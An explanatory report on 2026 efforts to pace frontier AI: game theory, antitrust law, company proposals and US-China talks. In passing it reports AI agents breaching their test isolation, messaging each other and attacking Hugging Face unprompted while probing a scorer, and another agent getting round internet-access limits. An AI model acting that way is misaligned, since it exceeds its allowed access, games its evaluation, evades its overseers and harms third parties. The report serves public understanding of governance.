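# Governments, international coordination on frontier AI, and the proposals for an international AI agency

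## Why would governments have to coordinate the pace of frontier AI?

International coordination on frontier AI is the attempt by governments to agree how fast, and on what conditions, developers may build it. "Frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of that work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States, with Chinese developers some months behind. Calls to slow down used to come mainly from academics and critics of the industry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, in 2026 they came increasingly from the companies' own founders and chief scientists, who said no company could slow down alone.

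A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust step by step until the model produces useful outputs. This training runs on tens of thousands of AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, which developers install in data centres. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Outsiders can count compute more easily than ideas or data because chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power.

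Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems, for example by having them write training code and run experiments. When each generation speeds up the development of the next, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

Proposals to restrain frontier AI development include pacing, pauses and permanent bans. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance while development continues. A pause stops a defined kind of development until some condition is met, and a permanent ban stops it with no condition for restarting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and says that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The choice affects what a government would have to check. Inspectors would check whether a forbidden activity is happening under a pause or a ban,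 but under pacing they would have to judge whether a permitted activity is going too fast.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. A share of code is weak evidence about the speed of research, and this figure comes from the company that sells the model. But METR, a non-profit outside the company that tests AI systems, also found rapid progress, with the length of software tasks that AI can complete on its own doubling roughly every four months. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) contrasts this rate with the slower progress of safety research and regulation. He also notes Anthropic's concession that full self-improvement had not arrived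 and that the trends might level off.

Automating AI development makes a slowdown look more useful but also makes it harder for one company to start. If AI speeds up the building of the next AI, a lead of a few months becomes a larger gap in capability than it used to be, so a company that stopped alone would fall further behind.

The other event was an accident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The test used agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to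 attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had instructed them to. The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly looking for information about how the test's automated scorer worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity only on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to the intrusion a day later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outsiders have limited knowledge of the incident. The three external investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, relied on often unreliable AI agents to sift the transcripts, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. OpenAI's own account drew partly on theirs, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

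The attack came out of internal testing, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered it. OpenAI responded by delaying its frontier training runs, which shows that a company can stop by itself for a while. But it also predicted that other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, would soon have comparable abilities, and its own delay could not prevent that.

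### The race as a two-player game

In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter that blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the lack of unilateral restraint. Axios likened the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. In a simple version, two developers each choose to pace or to race. Each outcome has two numbers for how good it is, the first for the first developer and the second for the other. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

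| First developer | Second developer | Cheating goes unnoticed | Cheating comes to light early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Paces | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Paces | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the column where cheating goes unnoticed, a developer whose rival paces gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better in both cases, so both sides race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they paced. Trust does not help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing.

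Now suppose that each side can detect cheating early and resumes its own work when it does. The cheat then gets only a short head start and earns 2. The honest side would probably lose less as well, but its payoff stays at 0 in the table, and any figure below 1 gives the same result. Each developer now does best by doing what the other does, since pacing earns 3 rather than 2 if the other paces, and racing still earns 1 rather than 0 if the other races. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a developer thinks the other will pace with probability p, pacing earns it 3p on average, and racing earns it 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Pacing earns more only when p is greater than one half.

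The ability to catch cheats would not by itself end a race already under way. Each side would also need reason to believe that the other was about to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Felstead attributes this to the fact that none could be confident the others would follow.

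The game omits some details that would change its result. There are more than two developers, and a single refusal may be enough to ruin an agreement. Developers also face the choice repeatedly, so they can retaliate and build trust, unless one of them expects automated research to give it a lead that nobody can close. The chance of detection and the size of penalties would raise or lower the 2 in the table. The payoffs are also in dispute. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. If he is right, racing is much less harmful than the table assumes and there may be no dilemma. His argument works best for harm to customers, but in July the harm fell on a third party during an internal test, where no buyer could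 punish anyone by refusing to buy.

The most awkward omission is the public. The first game would also describe a price cartel if "pace" meant keeping prices high and "race" meant undercutting competitors. A cartel's extra profit comes from its customers, and competition law exists to keep companies undercutting each other in games like that one.

### What companies can do without governments

A single company can test its models, hold one back, stop a training run or admit outside evaluators, but it is harder to get several companies to hold back together. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sets out a scheme for doing so. Developers would test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer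 would stop training and deploying it and notify the others. The other developers would then stop work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use and hold back related research. The first developer would contain the model, find out why it had failed and add safeguards. Work would resume once the model met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

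Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to hold developers to this: public pressure alone, a contract among the developers, separate contracts with one shared auditor whose adverse verdict on any model would stop them all, and a legal requirement. They liked public pressure least. They doubted that developers would sign a binding contract, and noted that a signatory could pay the penalty and carry on. They thought the shared auditor came close to the best balance between what was desirable and what was achievable.

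Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and when two models count as similar. Competitors would probably fight hardest over these two questions. A developer that was behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up. The tests are also risky, because the tester has to try to draw out the dangerous behaviour. Alaga and Schuett compared some of these tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists may make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The July attack began during a test of dangerous capabilities, with safeguards reduced.

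### The obstacle of competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a coordinated pause looks much like one, since rivals agree to stop work on new models and keep them off the market.

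Felstead applies this to the 2023 scheme. Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, while a contract among developers carries the most. The shared auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output, so a court might find an agreement among the companies despite their separate contracts. Alaga and Schuett had thought that contracts with a third party would avoid this problem, though they said they were not competition lawyers. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties could turn the 4 in the table into a 2, but they are also evidence that an agreement exists.

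If AI companies agree to slow down together, a safety motive may not protect them from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The law firm Holland & Knight advises in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court would see a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

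Other lawyers think the danger is overstated. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that serve a wider legitimate collaboration. The department's current antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, has said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* records. Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different acts. The precedent Woodward alluded to, a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, concerns technical information such as attack signatures and does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or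 on release dates.

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption, which Koenig (2026) describes as broad in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, has met suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that a plea for regulation combined with an exemption would protect incumbents from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In a November poll of competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer was to refuse an exemption but welcome official guidance. One expert recalled the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The European Commission dealt with a similar case among carmakers, which had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than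 the law required. The fine was about a billion dollars, according to Clubic.

### What only a government can change

Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would help with information sharing, where the main problem is cautious in-house lawyers, but it would not be enough for an agreement on pace. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a statement by federal agencies cannot protect companies from private plaintiffs or from claims under state law. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, as reported in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The allegation is unproven and rests largely on the companies' public statements, but a promise by federal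 prosecutors not to bring a case would not have prevented the suit.

Preventing such suits requires legislation, and Congress could act in two ways. The first is to let companies agree to delay AI development or release. A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect such agreements when they address listed dangers, including offensive cyber weapons and loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand and prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. The Just Security article on the bill is favourable, and its writers' institute advised the sponsors.

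Alternatively, Congress could require companies to stop at stated thresholds. Felstead argues that this would largely remove the competition-law problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A legal requirement would also bind developers that do not want to slow down. An exemption from competition law would let willing companies slow down together but give them no lawful way to make an unwilling rival join them.

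Both routes apply only within the United States. An American exemption does not bind the European Commission, which enforces its own competition law, and Congress cannot order a laboratory in China to stop training a model. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large American developers, has testified that the American lead over foreign models has shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A six-month American pause would probably not use up the whole lead, though it could, because foreign developers might slow down too. He attributes part of the narrowing to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and followers would lose some of that help if American companies stopped releasing stronger models. Still, no American company can be sure how much its foreign rivals would slow down, and it cannot bind them. Only Beijing can impose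 a duty on Chinese developers and only Washington can impose one on American developers, so the two players in the table become states, each with a reason to wait for the other to go first.

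## What have AI companies and researchers asked governments to do?

Some people have asked governments to slow AI down now, while others have asked only for the means to do it later, such as a way to check that every developer has complied. AI companies and their staff mostly asked for these means until September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. A government can build these means before deciding whether to slow AI down.

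### Requests before 2026

The 2023 pause letter called for an immediate six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the developers did not quickly agree on one. Amodei has since written that slowing down made little sense in 2023. In his view, the models of that time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling more capable ones.

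In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Their proposed authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or computing power. They did not ask anyone to stop developing AI in the meantime. The same month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but made no request that a government could act on.

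In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would permit. In October, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. These conditions make it closer to an open-ended pause than to a permanent ban.

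### The statements of June 2026

In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a warning about automated research. It wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). OpenAI's plan of the same month, *Built to benefit everyone*, favoured an international organisation that could slow development. Both companies treated a slowdown as something that might become necessary later.

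In a separate essay on American law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic had concentrated on them until then and, by his account, had helped pass them in California and New York. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before they may fly. He proposed that independent testers examine every model above a threshold of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government would be able to block the deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of them.

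Amodei said that governments might need harsher measures if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material, but he did not want to go further than the evidence supported. He was not yet asking for a slowdown. A testing rule may delay a release while the tests run, but it does not limit how fast a company that passes can build its next model.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise. The signatories warned that automated research might push AI capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and said that society might need "the option to buy time". Their only request was that the American government support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They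 did not specify the tools or propose an institution to run them.

Some readers nevertheless took the letter as a demand to slow down immediately. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) described it as a request to slow development until people could be sure of controlling the models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

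Published counts of the signatures differ because people kept signing. The list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The newsletter writer thezvi reported 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August, and Deseret News reported 1,376 on 12 August.

Anthropic employees provided 533 of the first day's signatures, nearly half the total, followed by 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A tally quoted by thezvi, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of staff who had signed by that evening at 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind. These shares are rough, but most employees of every company did not sign, though that is only weak evidence of disagreement. The signatories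 were unusually senior and included Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Employees of SpaceXAI were notably absent.

Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government" on how to do that.

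The signatories did not all agree, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take or whether automated research was the right target, and he hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if governments handled it carelessly, but he signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

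Other comments in akrolsmir's copy expressed a wider range of views. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while competitors continued. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many plans for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands, but signed in the hope of a better design. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that they would support any particular law or agency.

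Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too mild. He objected to phrases such as "may need", and said that if engineers gave a bridge comparable odds of disaster, it would close immediately. thezvi agreed with him about the danger but defended the wording because it let people who disagreed about the risks sign the same letter. The wording suits a petition, but a government would have to answer the questions that Achiam raised before it could act on the letter.

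### Amodei's three steps

On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a day later, called for developers to slow down now.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents might do without instructions. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not explain how he had arrived at those dates. He thought that a delay of even a year or two would greatly reduce the risk if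 researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He said the steps did not have to happen strictly in this order.

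Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, as a Google researcher noted when she signed the July letter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been more sceptical because he thinks customers already give companies enough reason to make their models behave well.

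### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's next essay was a proposal for Congress, where Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again refused to support a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits were great, and that developers could build it safely. He proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe:

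- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before they released it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
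- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei called this a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The pace of development would depend on progress in safeguards. The government could block training or deployment if capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security.

This request went much further than the one in June, when Amodei wanted the government to be able to keep a dangerous model from the public. He now wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, which would cover the kind of testing that led to the July attack.

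He also joined the dispute over whether federal law should override state laws on AI safety, arguing that federal rules should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, according to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies that obeyed the new rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. His legislative programme for China relied on export controls that would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely. The aim was for American companies to keep enough of a lead to be careful.

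A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability, and said these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI thought the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

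OpenAI favoured measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so a lower number is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that Pachocki conceded the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains models make by reasoning through a problem step by step. According to the same report, Altman and Brockman suggested no means of enforcement and did not mention government intervention. In July OpenAI had wanted the American government to lead the work, and in November it asked for shared standards without saying who would impose them.

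| Call | Addressed to | Did it seek a slowdown now? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Developers, then governments | Yes, for six months |
| OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 | Governments | No, an inspecting authority for later |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Governments | No, bans on particular uses and behaviours |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | The world at large | A halt to work on superintelligence only |
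| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The American government | No, only the tools for one |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies and governments | Yes, without a full stop |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Congress | Yes, by law |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Only where safeguards fell short |

### Do these calls serve the companies that make them?

Critics have accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that only laboratories with large legal teams could cope with Amodei's rules, so the incumbents would write them and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had ignored the problem of controlling the regulators. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

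The complaint about regulators goes too far, because Amodei asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. The complaint about incumbents is partly right, because a firm trying to reach the frontier would face requirements that today's leaders did not face while they were growing. But the burden of testing and embedded evaluators would fall mostly on the frontier companies, and a small firm that builds products on their models would avoid most of it.

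Self-interest is easier to see in Amodei's proposals on China and distillation, which would directly hold back Anthropic's competitors. Distillation also matters to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Other large laboratories had championed openness only days before the July letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic did not join the open letter defending open-weight models, Willison notes, though it said it had never advocated banning them. There is also a safety argument for Amodei's proposals, since a developer that copies a dangerous capability may leave out the safeguards. The commercial benefit to Anthropic does not disprove that argument, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

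The companies had another reason to want written rules in July. Over the previous two months, the Trump administration had been restricting frontier models under few published rules. Export controls had made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, Nolan reports. A company facing such restrictions might prefer a predictable law, however dangerous it thought AI was.

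Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, rejected accusations of ulterior motives. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere, and he suspected that the accusations came partly from fear that the warnings were true. He is probably a good judge of his colleagues, but their sincerity does not show what a company's lobbyists will do. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine but still did not want him to set the pace, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. By November, Amodei himself was writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

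Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, agreed with many of the November proposals but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. By his account, that draft would have overridden certain state laws and allowed the government to block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his conclusion that Anthropic wants to race with as little democratic oversight as possible.

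If Bullock describes the October draft correctly, it contradicts what Amodei asked for a month later on both points. Bullock's conclusion is still too sweeping, because Anthropic had supported state transparency laws and Amodei had publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to override state regulation. But those laws mostly required disclosure, while the October draft concerned the power to stop a company. On that power, Anthropic lobbied for weaker rules than Amodei's essays called for.

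Other critics thought even the essay asked for too little. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so testing one model at a time could simply give companies official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Companies that mainly wanted to protect their business would hardly ask for such a law, and Amodei explicitly opposes a pause.

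### What the companies have given up

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were due to follow. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He acknowledged that smaller research runs were continuing and would make up some of the lost time.

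Little commercial damage is visible yet. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November, and the price rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. One day's price may reflect other news, but investors did not panic. Anthropic also said it was holding back further general releases until it got better at detecting misuse, though it had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month.

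Anthropic's other concession was to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. This is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he expects the wait could grow.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposed that once full self-improvement took off, six more generations of models might bring AI to a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because older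 models could keep doing research during each wait.

OpenAI has stopped more of its work than Anthropic, but under more pressure. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that it paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it says this pause had "a real competitive cost". According to Webtekno, the September pause followed several security incidents. In one, an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot, and users' images leaked. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI might have had to stop after such failures regardless of its views on the industry's pace. On 1 December it was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

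Neither company's example stopped Google, which released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This fits Amodei's argument that only a law will bind everyone.

Six weeks is also far short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a real difference. The size of the voluntary delays cannot settle the dispute over motives, because a cynic and someone who accepts that a company cannot slow down much alone would both expect short ones. A better test, proposed by Bullock, is to draft a strong federal bill along the lines of Amodei's essay and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the programme as possible one of his top priorities.

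## What have the United States and China agreed about AI risk?

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither government had announced any agreement to slow AI development. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and after each meeting the two governments gave separate accounts that only partly overlap. A promise that only one side has reported may still be real, but the other side can more easily deny having made it.

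### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and no second round followed under President Joe Biden.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little change from either country, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine. They did not agree on any way to check compliance, and nuclear command systems are among both countries' most closely guarded secrets. The statement also did not cover the earlier stages of a crisis, when commanders might already be using software to judge whether an attack was under way. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US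 to work with China to promote AI governance*.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement, and Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed it on 19 May, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminal hackers. Guo's published remarks do not mention a protocol. The White House does not seem to have given AI much prominence. The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal* covers trade, rare earths, aircraft, farm goods and Iran but does not mention AI.

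Anthropic had recently withheld its model Mythos from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it, which helps explain Bessent's concern. Hackers threaten both countries, so this is an easier subject than the pace of development, but it is still complicated because several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models.

Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested keeping American chip exports out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere, TAG24 reported. That proved difficult, partly because Bessent was handling both AI and trade.

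### Washington, September 2026

Over the summer, experts from American and Chinese universities and think tanks also discussed the dangers of AI in unofficial meetings, which diplomats call track two talks. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of these talks. Participants can try out ideas without committing their governments.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in one sentence that they also discussed AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent used these meetings to work on the incident channel.

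After Xi's three-day visit to Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The administration also announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording.

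The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. In November, Xinhua's English account still reported Xi as talking about artificial intelligence. The difference could matter in a binding agreement. If "super intelligence" had its usual meaning, a channel for "SI incidents" would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

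On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He repeated that they had agreed to set up an alert channel but did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

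### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. These quotations come from a secondhand report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), so the wording may be slightly off.

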